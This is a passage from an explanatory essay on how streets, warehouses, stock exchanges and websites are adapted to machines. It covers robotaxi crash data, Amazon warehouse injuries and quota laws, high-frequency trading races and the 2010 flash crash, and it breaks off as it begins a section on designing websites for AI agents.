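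*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, reports similar results from older data covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans. The city figures are rough because the whole comparison includes only 64 Waymo crashes, but they suggest the average may not hold everywhere.

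Quartz (2026) reports other limits that analysts have raised, including that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also counts a crash only if something touches its car. That matches how police records count vehicles, but it leaves out a cyclist who falls while swerving round a stopped Waymo, or a patient in an ambulance that can't get past one.

Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. It thinks the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

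### How people behave around the cars

If Millard-Ball is right, we should see people walking out in front of robotaxis. Crash rates can't test this, because nobody knows how many people stepped out and weren't hurt.

*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) found that some pedestrians did the reverse and hesitated while a car was turning left. It counted 14 cases with human drivers and nine with automated vehicles, and it treats the nine as worrying because there were few automated vehicles in the data. Human drivers often slowed down early, which seemed to show people that they could go. The automated vehicles kept a smoother speed, and some pedestrians slowed as the vehicle entered the junction. Twenty-three cases can't establish much, but they suggest a gap in the model. People decide whether to cross based on how likely they think the car is to yield, and they may not be able to tell that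 a car is certain to stop.

Pedestrians don't always want cars to stop. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, a blog post that discusses the Ng dispute, describes a pedestrian walking towards the road to cross behind a passing car. The driver sees the pedestrian, brakes and waves, and both lose time.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested what happens when a car doesn't always give way. They were concerned with the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine stops making progress because people learn that it will yield to everyone. In their model, the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between going slow and going fast. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always some chance that the car will keep going, so the pedestrian can't count on it to yield.

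Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps so that they moved slowly too. In the recorded moments when the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian ended up going first 57% of the time. The volunteers behaved as though a clash would be only as bad as losing about three seconds. This makes sense for a very slow vehicle with someone on board ready to cut the power, though it would be absurd for a real collision.

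The operator had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose, and would have been less aggressive without an operator to stop the car. The sample is tiny, but these volunteers were sure the vehicle would stop and behaved as Millard-Ball predicted.

Soni and Fox suggest that a car could be assertive without hitting anyone, because coming uncomfortably close may be threat enough. This might keep traffic moving without fences, but it would also deliberately bring back some of the fear that stopped people in Los Angeles from raising their hands. A city might reasonably want a say before a company changes how assertive its cars are.

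Drivers take advantage of cautious cars too. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers describe robotaxis that let other cars cut in, and one recalls seeing a robotaxi wait for more than 30 minutes. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises earlier video research on stand-offs in which a self-driving car repeatedly stops and starts, and nobody can tell who is going first.

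A car that stops when it is unsure protects whoever is in front of it but holds up everyone behind. After a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, a Fortune headline described "Waymo chaos" and cited an expert who thought the likely cause was poor operations management, not a software flaw. A fire engine stuck behind the stopped cars would be delayed in either case.

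### Rules for streets and kerbs

Robotaxis also need places to stop. Passengers in the robotaxi study complained of "invisible bus stops", fixed pick-up points they had to walk to and the system didn't always locate accurately. A city might welcome fixed points because they keep cars from stopping at arbitrary places, but passengers lose one of the main advantages of a taxi.

Cars waiting for passengers can disrupt traffic more than cars picking them up. Millard-Ball imagines 70,000 people leaving a Super Bowl, each with a car told to reach the kerb at exactly the right moment. The cars would bring the area to a standstill by creeping round the block while they waited. A June 2026 report in Streetsblog San Francisco described a study in which driverless taxis spent as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis did. A month earlier, the site ran an opinion piece by Jordan Justus, who wants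 cities to charge for kerb space before driverless fleets grow.

The European Clean Cities Campaign's *Whose streets?* goes further, calling for local authorities to have the power to decide where and when automated vehicles operate, and how many. It proposes limiting robotaxis in city centres with good public transport and charging them for using the roads, with heavy charges for driving around empty and exemptions for disabled people who depend on cars. It also calls for more 20 mph limits, which automated vehicles should never break. This approach is roughly the opposite of the Los Angeles ordinance, because it regulates the vehicles and lets people walk as they did before.

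Other campaigners want a higher safety standard. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) sets out a rule from the group Families for Safe Streets that would require automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse in any of the conditions they are approved for.

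By its own figures, Waymo meets the tenfold standard for serious-injury crashes (about a nineteenth as many as human drivers) and pedestrian injury crashes (a thirteenth), but not for injury crashes overall (more than a sixth). Waymo may have more trouble meeting the requirement never to be worse, because its comparison leaves out freeways, and California ordered its cars off freeways in November 2026.

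Waymo's case for expanding rests mainly on its safety record. It estimates that its driving prevents one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days, so any rule that keeps its cars off the road would let some of those crashes happen. This argument is strong when a robotaxi replaces a car driven by a person, but weaker in a city centre where the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. City centres are also where Clean Cities most wants to limit robotaxis.

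## Warehouses laid out for robots

A warehouse owner can arrange the whole floor around robots and tell people where to stand, whereas cities have to divide their streets between cars and pedestrians. Amazon said it had more than 750,000 robots when it opened a new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana. GeekWire now puts the number at more than a million, and Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks it may be as high as 1.5 million. Amazon's operations employ roughly the same number of people worldwide.

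### From aisles to a fenced grid

In a traditional warehouse, a worker with an order to fill walks to fixed shelves, collects each item and puts everything in a container for packing, according to *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024). Some companies assign each worker a zone, which shortens the walk. OnLabor reports that workers at Amazon warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete floors.

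In a robotic warehouse, robots bring the shelves to the workers. Supply Chain Dive toured one in Kent, Washington, which has about 3,500 workers and can handle more than a million items a day. Workers unload goods from trucks onto a conveyor belt, which takes them to fixed stations where other workers put them into pods, which are mobile shelving units. Low, flat robots called Hercules carry the pods around a fenced area next to the stations.

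When a customer orders something, a robot fetches a pod that contains it. Amazon explains that its Hercules robot uses a camera to read a grid of coded markers on the floor, which it needs to work out its position and find the pod. The robot controls some of its own movements, but central planning software directs it overall. It brings the pod to a picking station, where a projector shines a light on the right part of the shelf. A worker takes out the item and puts it in a bin that goes on to packing. The robot then takes the pod away and another arrives.

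This is about as complete an example of enveloping as there is. The robot can follow markers instead of recognising its surroundings, and the fence keeps out most unpredictable things. This layout also makes the building hard to use without machines. The pods move all day, so nothing has a permanent place, and a person who wanted a particular toaster would have to look up its location in the software.

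### Going through the fence

When an item falls out of a pod or a robot stalls, only authorised specialists may go in to deal with it. At Kent, workers called floor monitors restart robots and clear obstructions.

Anyone who enters the robots' area must first make themselves visible to the robots. According to Amazon, Gregory Moss is one of 25 to 30 people on his shift at a California warehouse who wear a vest for this purpose. If an item falls, Moss activates an "access path" on the vest, then walks out to get it. The vest signals the robots to slow down or change their routes to avoid him. TechCrunch thought it looked more like suspenders attached to an electronic utility belt. Training, physical barriers and the robots' own obstacle detection also protect Moss, so his safety shouldn't depend on the vest alone.

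A warehouse can require everyone on the floor to carry a transmitter, which no city could require of its pedestrians. Most workers, though, must simply stay off the floor.

Newer robots may not need the fence. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) calls barriers the classical approach to safety and discusses a system that instead surrounds each robot with a safety field that changes as the robot moves. Amazon's Proteus robot, which can haul nearly 900 pounds, already travels among workers. An upgraded mobile robot can also respond to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). But Kent still has its fence, and an owner might well keep one even with smarter robots, because machines can move faster when they don't have to avoid people.

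### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

The best evidence on how this layout affects worker injuries is in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

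George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) defines a severe injury as one that makes an employee miss work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, which include sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, often lead to reassignment or light duty but not to time off.

A plain comparison of injury rates could mislead, since robotic warehouses may differ from traditional ones in size, age or location. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists its method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences", which compares changes instead of levels. If minor injuries per 1,000 workers rise from 4 to 7 in the week of a big sale at robotic warehouses, and from 4 to 5 at traditional ones, the extra rise at the robotic sites is 2. Subtracting one change from the other cancels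 out any feature of the buildings that adds the same number of injuries every week. A third difference repeats the subtraction across another division in the data, to remove other trends that might have affected the robotic sites.

This method is much better than comparing averages, but it can't rule out every other explanation. For instance, if Amazon sent more inexperienced temporary staff to robotic sites for big sales, that could account for some of the extra injuries.

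Minor injuries at robotic warehouses rose especially sharply around Prime Day (Amazon's annual sale) and the winter holidays, when orders increase. The robots are there all year, so the timing suggests that faster work explains at least part of the rise in injuries, as Burtch and colleagues conclude.

The fall in severe injuries is unsurprising. Lifting, carrying and frequent bending are the most consistently reported risk factors for lower back pain in manual handling, according to *Adjustments in Shoulder and Back Kinematics during Repetitive Palletizing Tasks*. Robots now do much of the carrying. At Shreveport, a system called Sequoia also brings goods to workers between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, so they don't have to squat or reach overhead.

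But walking to the next shelf also gave a picker's arms and shoulders a break. When pods come one after another, the worker makes the same few movements all day. The researchers read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older warehouses. Some also said they had to pick two to three times as fast. The repetition burned some of them out and left others "zoned out".

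Faster picking can make a shift more harmful even when each pick is safer. If the pick rate triples and better shelf heights make each pick 40% less likely to cause a strain, strains per hour worked rise by 80%, because 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

Whether total injuries go up depends on the ratio of severe to minor ones. On the study's figures, a traditional warehouse with 100 of each a year would have 60 severe and 177 minor injuries with robots, or 237 instead of 200. The total falls only if severe injuries initially outnumber minor ones by nearly two to one. Plenty of workers would accept more sprains in exchange for fewer broken legs, but robots don't make that trade necessary. They remove the walking and carrying at any pick rate, and the company decides how much faster people should then work.

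### Amazon's account of its injury rates

Amazon has long argued that robots make its warehouses safer. Ofori Agboka, a vice president who runs human resources for its operations, told Koetsier in November 2026 that robots had contributed to a 43% fall in the company's recordable incident rate over six years. In the United States, a recordable injury is generally one that needs more than first aid, so the rate includes many of the minor injuries in the study as well as the severe ones.

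Internal records described in the AI Incident Database show that Amazon aimed to cut its injury rate by 20% in 2018, but the rate rose. It aimed for a 5% cut the next year, and the rate rose again. In 2019, serious injury rates were highest during the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday, contrary to what Amazon had said publicly.

The investigative outlet Reveal, which obtained those records, found that serious injuries were 50% more common at robotic warehouses than at others between 2016 and 2019, Engadget reported. Much of the apparent conflict with the 40% fall in severe injuries probably arises because Reveal counted injuries that put people on restricted duties as serious, while the later study counts many of those as non-severe. Reveal also compared raw rates without adjusting for other differences between the sites.

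Amazon's 43% is an average for the whole company, so it can't show whether robotic warehouses are now safer than traditional ones. The study can't either, because its data end in 2020 and Amazon has changed its equipment since. Finding out would require repeating the comparison with newer records.

### Laws on warehouse quotas

Amazon can hold workers to a pace because its systems record what they do. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how warehouses set productivity targets and use data from each worker's handheld device to check whether they are met. The UIC Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023), a survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, found connections among work intensity, electronic monitoring, and workers' health and safety. A survey taken at one time can't establish which causes which, but the findings are consistent with the injury study.

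Several states have passed laws about these targets. California's, Assembly Bill 701, took effect in January 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since adopted similar ones. The California law applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, including how many tasks it requires in what period and what can happen to someone who misses it. Workers can ask for their own speed data for the past 90 days. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

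A quota also must not stop people from taking meal and rest breaks, following safety rules or using the bathroom. Bathroom time includes a reasonable time to walk there, which matters to someone at a fixed station in a very large building. Minnesota goes further and requires an investigation when a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average.

None of these laws caps the pick rate. An employer can set a very high quota as long as it puts the quota in writing and leaves time for breaks and safety.

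In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses, saying it had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas and assesses people partly by comparing them with their colleagues. A target based on comparison is harder to state in a written notice, and it could be worse for workers than a fixed one because it rises when their colleagues speed up.

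There is evidence that a state will enforce its quota law, but little evidence that these laws have made work slower or safer. Amazon's falling injury rate doesn't help answer this, because the 43% figure combines states with and without quota laws.

### Jobs at the edge of the fence

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents about Amazon's plans to automate 75% of its operations. According to Fortune (2025), this would let the company avoid hiring about 600,000 people, equal to about half its US workforce of 1.2 million. Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers* gives a nearer target of avoiding more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. Neither figure refers to layoffs. According to Chain Store Age, an Amazon spokesman said the documents reflected one team's view and not the company's overall hiring strategy.

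A year later, Hale (2026), in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*, reported record seasonal recruitment. Amazon still needs a great many people at its busiest time of year, but this doesn't refute the documents, since a company can hire more temporary staff in December while needing fewer permanent ones.

Automation doesn't always go to plan. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations. But GeekWire reports that Amazon plans to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026. One of its arms, Sparrow, already moves individual items from one container to another, which is close to what a human picker does.

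Amazon says robots have also created more than 700 categories of new jobs, including robotic floor monitors and maintenance engineers. In Fortune (2019), Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said robots "extend human capability" by moving people to what they do best, such as problem-solving and using common sense.

That description fits a floor monitor's job, but not a picker's. The software chooses which pod comes next, and a light shows which item to take. The picker decides little except how fast to reach for it, and Amazon measures that speed.

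## Stock exchanges built for trading algorithms

Amazon still needs people partly because unfamiliar objects are hard for robots to grasp. Trading shares involves no objects, only prices and rules, so it is complex but easy in Floridi's terms, and stock exchanges have handed almost all of it to machines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) described how trading moved from people shouting on exchange floors to computers, and how trading times fell from seconds to milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and then to microseconds (millionths). Exchanges record every order, so researchers can measure the gains and losses more exactly in trading than on a highway or in a warehouse.

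### From the floor to the order book

Before trading was computerized, a pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM had two main options, according to *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007). It could hire a dealer to find someone willing to sell all 30,000 at once. Or it could hire a floor broker, who stood where IBM traded on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) floor and bought a few shares at a time over the day. The broker had to be discreet, because a large purchase could push the price up before it was finished.

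Each stock also had a specialist, a dealer with a privileged position on the floor and a duty to help keep trading orderly. Specialists had to publish the best current prices, which their clerks typed in by hand. By late 2002 the clerks were typing from open to close and barely keeping up.

An electronic order book replaces the crowd on the trading floor with a list of orders. A trader sends in a limit order, which names the stock, the number of shares, whether to buy or sell, and the worst price the trader will accept. If the order matches one already on the list, the trade happens immediately at the waiting order's price. Otherwise, the new order joins the list.

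Software ranks the waiting orders by price and then by time. Suppose Ann offers 500 shares at $10.02, then Ben offers 300 at $10.01, and then Cara offers 400 at $10.01. A buyer now orders 600 shares at up to $10.02. Ben and Cara sell before Ann because their price is better, although she offered first. Ben offered before Cara, so he sells all 300 of his shares and she sells 300 of her 400.

Markets run by people used versions of the same rules, but computers apply time priority much more literally, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. On a trading floor, nobody could tell which of two brokers had shouted a thousandth of a second earlier. An exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs orders, handles the messages about each stock one at a time, so even if a million arrived at the same instant, it would have to put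 one of them first.

### Rules that favoured automatic quotes

Mahoney and Rauterberg argue in *The Regulation of Trading Markets* that technology made electronic trading possible, but regulation also did much to shape it. Congress called for a national system of linked, competing markets in 1975, when manual trading floors still dominated, and the changes that opened the way for trading programs came later.

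Hudson River Trading (2010), a high-speed trading firm, writes approvingly of these changes to the stock market. The Order Handling Rules of 1996 let all investors' orders compete to set the best price. Regulation ATS set rules for automated venues where investors could trade with each other without a dealer in between. In 2001 exchanges switched from pricing shares in fractions of a dollar to pricing them in cents, which let traders undercut each other by much smaller amounts.

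Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, did more than any other change to empty the NYSE floor. Under the earlier rules, an exchange was not supposed to "trade through" the best price displayed on another exchange by filling an order at a worse one. This protection covered prices that people quoted by hand, so a fast electronic exchange might have to wait for a slow one to update its quote. Regulation NMS left floor trading legal but ended the protection for manual quotes, so other exchanges no longer had to wait for the floor.

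In October 2006 the NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its quotes. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed stocks in 2005 and 2009. Between those years, the exchange's average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, and its share of trading in these stocks fell from 79% to 25%. The number of trades rose from 2.9 million a day to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The SEC noted that these figures don't show whether long-term investors were better or worse off.

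### Renting space beside the matching engine

Once arrival time decided who got a trade, being near the exchange's computers became valuable, and exchanges started to charge for it. In co-location, a trading firm rents rack space for its servers close to the matching engine. Many exchanges also offer direct data feeds, which deliver prices faster than the consolidated feed that combines quotes from all exchanges.

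The SEC must approve a US exchange's co-location terms, which must not discriminate unfairly and must set reasonable fees. So in principle any firm can buy the same position, which was not true of the specialist's spot on the floor. But specialists had obligations in return for their privileges, while the trading firms that have largely replaced them can stop trading whenever they like.

Many of these firms post offers to buy and sell the same stock and earn the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. Someone has to do this, because buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment. Some of them also make money by racing to trade against other firms' out-of-date quotes.

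### A race for an old quote

Suppose a trading firm offers 10,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $100.01 each. The price of S&P 500 futures, contracts on the index's future value, then jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $100.05, but the old offer is still open for a moment. The firm's software sends a message to cancel it, and four other firms send orders to buy. If a buy order arrives first, its sender gains 4 cents a share, or $400, and the firm that posted the offer loses the same amount.

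All five firms saw the same public price at the same time. The profit here comes from the exchange's rule that one message has to be first, whereas in older models of trading, people profit from knowing something that others don't.

If the five firms are equally fast, each wins a fifth of the time. The firm that posted the offer therefore loses $400 in four races out of five, or an average of $320 per race, and has to earn this back from investors who aren't in the race. If it sells them 100,000 shares between races, it must charge about a third of a cent more per share, which widens the spread.

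When five equally fast trading firms race to make the same trade, each wins about a fifth of the time. If one gets a few microseconds faster, it wins most of the races until the others catch up. Then each firm is back to winning a fifth of them, and all five have paid for new equipment. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) call this race a symptom of flawed market design. They estimated that trading on price gaps between just S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the index was worth about $75 million a year.

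The windows for such trades have become much shorter. Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that traders had commonly measured the race in milliseconds a decade earlier, but now measured it in microseconds or even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). To keep up, firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, chips with the trading program built into the hardware, and rooftop space at exchanges, though none of these gives investors new information about what a company is worth.

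### What the races cost investors

Ordinary market data can't reveal a race because they omit the losers. If a firm tries to buy at an old quote and arrives too late, the order book doesn't record the attempt. But the exchange notifies the firm that its order failed. Aquilina and colleagues realised that they could use these failure messages to identify the losers as well as the winners.

Britain's financial regulator, where two of the three researchers worked, obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange for the country's 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

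For a typical company among the largest 100, the study found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds. Firms spent heavily to win these races, but in about 4% of them, small random delays inside the exchange's own system gave the win to a message that had arrived slightly later than a rival's.

Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these 100 companies. The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner lost money if it held the shares for a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did 80% of the trading against outdated quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so much of the money came from other participants.

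The cost to investors is about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the value of a trade. Someone buying £10,000 of shares pays about 50p, and a fund trading £1 billion pays about £50,000. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this when planning their retirement, though many will pay a little of it through their pension funds.

These races still involve large sums in total, which the researchers estimate at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain, because it assumes that other markets resemble London. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages have to be to count as a race. The researchers also estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of an immediate trade, as measured by the spread, by 17%.

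### Cheaper trading for small investors

Investors weren't necessarily better off with clerks and specialists. When American exchanges priced shares in sixteenths of a dollar, the spread was at least 6.25 cents, so someone who bought 100 shares and sold them again lost at least $6.25 to it. Pricing in cents lowered that minimum to $1.

The effect of trading programs themselves is harder to measure, because so much else was changing. Hendershott and colleagues tested it using a change the NYSE made in 2003, when it replaced the clerks' typing with software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Programs could then react to prices much sooner. The exchange started with six large stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched the rest on 27 May. During the rollout, the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that hadn't,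 so a general rise in the market could not explain the difference.

Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks. Spreads narrowed for large companies, which the researchers attributed to algorithmic trading. They found no clear effect for smaller companies, but most of those switched on the last day, which left little to compare. The published version, *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011), also reports narrower spreads for large stocks in particular.

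Spreads probably narrowed because a program can cancel an outdated quote before someone takes advantage of it, whereas a person often can't. A firm that loses less to outdated quotes can offer better prices. But investors didn't get all of the benefit. To the researchers' surprise, the firms posting quotes earned more per trade than before, perhaps because only a few had good enough programs to compete.

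These results are compatible with the London study, because Hendershott and colleagues measured the effect of replacing people with programs, while Aquilina and colleagues measured what fast traders later gained at the expense of each other and slower investors. Aquilina and colleagues also accept that electronic markets have made trading cheaper overall, but they note that most of the drop in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were racing over microseconds. Small investors got most of their savings from automation and from pricing in cents, so they would lose little if exchanges stopped rewarding speed advantages of a few microseconds.

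Large investors are in a less comfortable position. The pension fund now uses a program to hide its order by splitting it into small pieces, often at random, as the discreet floor broker once did by hand. Other firms use programs to look for the pattern and buy first. The SEC quoted a 2003 treatise on markets that calls such traders "parasitic", but asked in 2010 whether fast programs had made the problem worse or had given large investors better ways to hide their orders, and either is plausible.

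### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all in one auction at a single price. In the fund example, the firm would usually have time to cancel its offer at $100.01. Even if it didn't, the four buyers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $100.05 and leave little profit. Being 10 microseconds faster would help only if the futures price moved in roughly the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

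A person wouldn't notice a wait of a tenth of a second, but a firm that buys in one market and sells in another might, because the second price could move while it waited for the first auction. Switching alone would also be awkward for an exchange, because the races would continue everywhere else. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues where American stocks trade.

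Exchanges also have a financial reason not to switch. In a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Budish discusses how modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of its income. The firms that win races also have good reason to defend the current design.

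A speed bump is a smaller change. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming messages by 350 microseconds, but it updates certain orders, whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges, without that delay. By the time a fast trader's message gets through, IEX has already corrected the prices of those orders. A delay applied equally to everything would achieve nothing, because whoever was first before it would still be first after it. The speed bump doesn't protect ordinary quotes, because the messages to cancel them are delayed too.

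Other exchanges have proposed speed bumps, including the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. An exchange can protect ordinary quotes by delaying only the orders that would trade against them and letting cancellations through at once. This gives the firms that post quotes more time to cancel them, which an investor trying to buy at the displayed price may find unfair. Regulators have ruled on several proposals, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus on what the rules should be. Their estimate of a 17% saving applies to designs that end the races completely, so a delay that protects only some orders should save less.

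Some obvious remedies would backfire. In 2010 the SEC asked whether orders should have to stay in place for a minimum time, such as one second, before traders could cancel them. That would stop firms from flooding exchanges with orders they cancel almost at once. But it would also force the firm in the example to leave its offer at $100.01 in place, where someone could take it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

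On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official investigation, which traced the trigger to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

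Using volume as a guide is sensible on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, but dangerous when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which is 9% of a volume of 30,000 a minute. If that back-and-forth trading had doubled the volume to 60,000 a minute, the program would have sold 5,400 a minute, even with no new buyers.

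Waiting orders to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then reopened with an auction to set a starting price, similar to the auctions that Budish and colleagues propose exchanges run all day. Prices steadied and began to rise.

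CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. More than half of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading stopped, so the market can't have recovered simply because the seller had finished.

Individual stocks had no such pause. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than minutes earlier. Many of the orders came from small investors, including people who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a price fell below a certain level. Some trades happened at a penny because dealers had posted offers to buy at that price, never expecting anyone to accept. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m.

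On this evidence, high-speed traders didn't cause the crash, but they didn't absorb the selling either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest firms traded in the same way during the fall as on the three days before. Together, those firms and the slower traders who also bought and sold through the day never held more than 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. The futures market didn't require them to buy more. Such a requirement might have helped slightly, but it is hard to believe that a few dealers would have bought $4 billion of contracts in a falling market just because of a rule.

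Regulators responded by requiring more pauses. The existing rules for stopping the whole market dated from October 1988 and required a fall of at least 10%, so the crash did not trigger them. Under the new rules, described in WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

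A trial that began in June 2010 introduced trading pauses for individual stocks. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the commission approved a more thorough system called "limit up-limit down" on 31 May 2012. For most of the day, a large company's stock can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the stock can't trade below $38. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. After years of removing delays, exchanges added these pauses for moments when people might need time to work out what was happening.

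### The rules in 2026

In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing what was left of the rule against executing a trade at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) calls this one of the most significant potential changes to American stock markets in two decades. The proposal would also end the ban on "locked" and "crossed" markets, in which one exchange displays a buying price equal to or higher than the selling price displayed on another.

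The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the rule had hindered the market's growth and that repeal would simplify trading and reduce costs, according to *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026). He may be right about costs, because a firm that must respect the best quote on every exchange has to watch every exchange, and might save money if it could ignore some of the smaller ones. But an investor's order could then fill at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) also identifies possible consequences for brokers' practices and market data. The SEC asked for comments by 17 August.

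The proposal shows how hard it can be to undo an adaptation. Regulation NMS pushed the NYSE to automate by withdrawing protection from manual quotes. Removing protection from automatic quotes too would not bring back the clerks, the floor brokers or the specialists' obligations, because trading no longer depends on them. Small investors can still decide what to buy and at what price, but they have no practical way to trade on an exchange without a machine filling the order.

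American stock exchanges have also been moving towards near-continuous hours. S&P 500 futures were already trading around the clock in 2010, apart from a 15-minute maintenance break. Longer hours are convenient for people who work during the day or live in other time zones. But limit up-limit down applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. Fewer buyers are usually active at night, so one large order can move prices further. An exchange that opens overnight therefore needs some other way to stop a fall.

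AI agents that place orders for people would be too slow to win a latency race. One second of deciding is at least 100,000 times the usual winning margin in London. Like any other slow investor, an agent could leave a quote on the list that went out of date long before it reacted. It could also do serious damage if its instructions were as careless as the mutual fund company's in 2010. Many agents built on the same model might also respond to the same news by selling together. The simplest protection is a minimum selling price, which the 2010 program lacked.

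## Websites rebuilt for AI agents

Developers design ordinary websites for people who can see the page, so an AI agent has to work out which button to press. Trading programs never have to do this on an electronic stock exchange, because the exchange takes orders in a fixed format.

*Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for developers by Kulikowski and More, describes three ways an agent can read a page. It can take a screenshot and use a vision model to pick out buttons and boxes. It can read the page's HTML. It can also read the accessibility tree, a summary that browsers produce for screen readers and similar software, which gives the role, name and state of each control. Many agents combine these methods. The agent then guesses which control it needs, clicks or types, and checks the page for the result.

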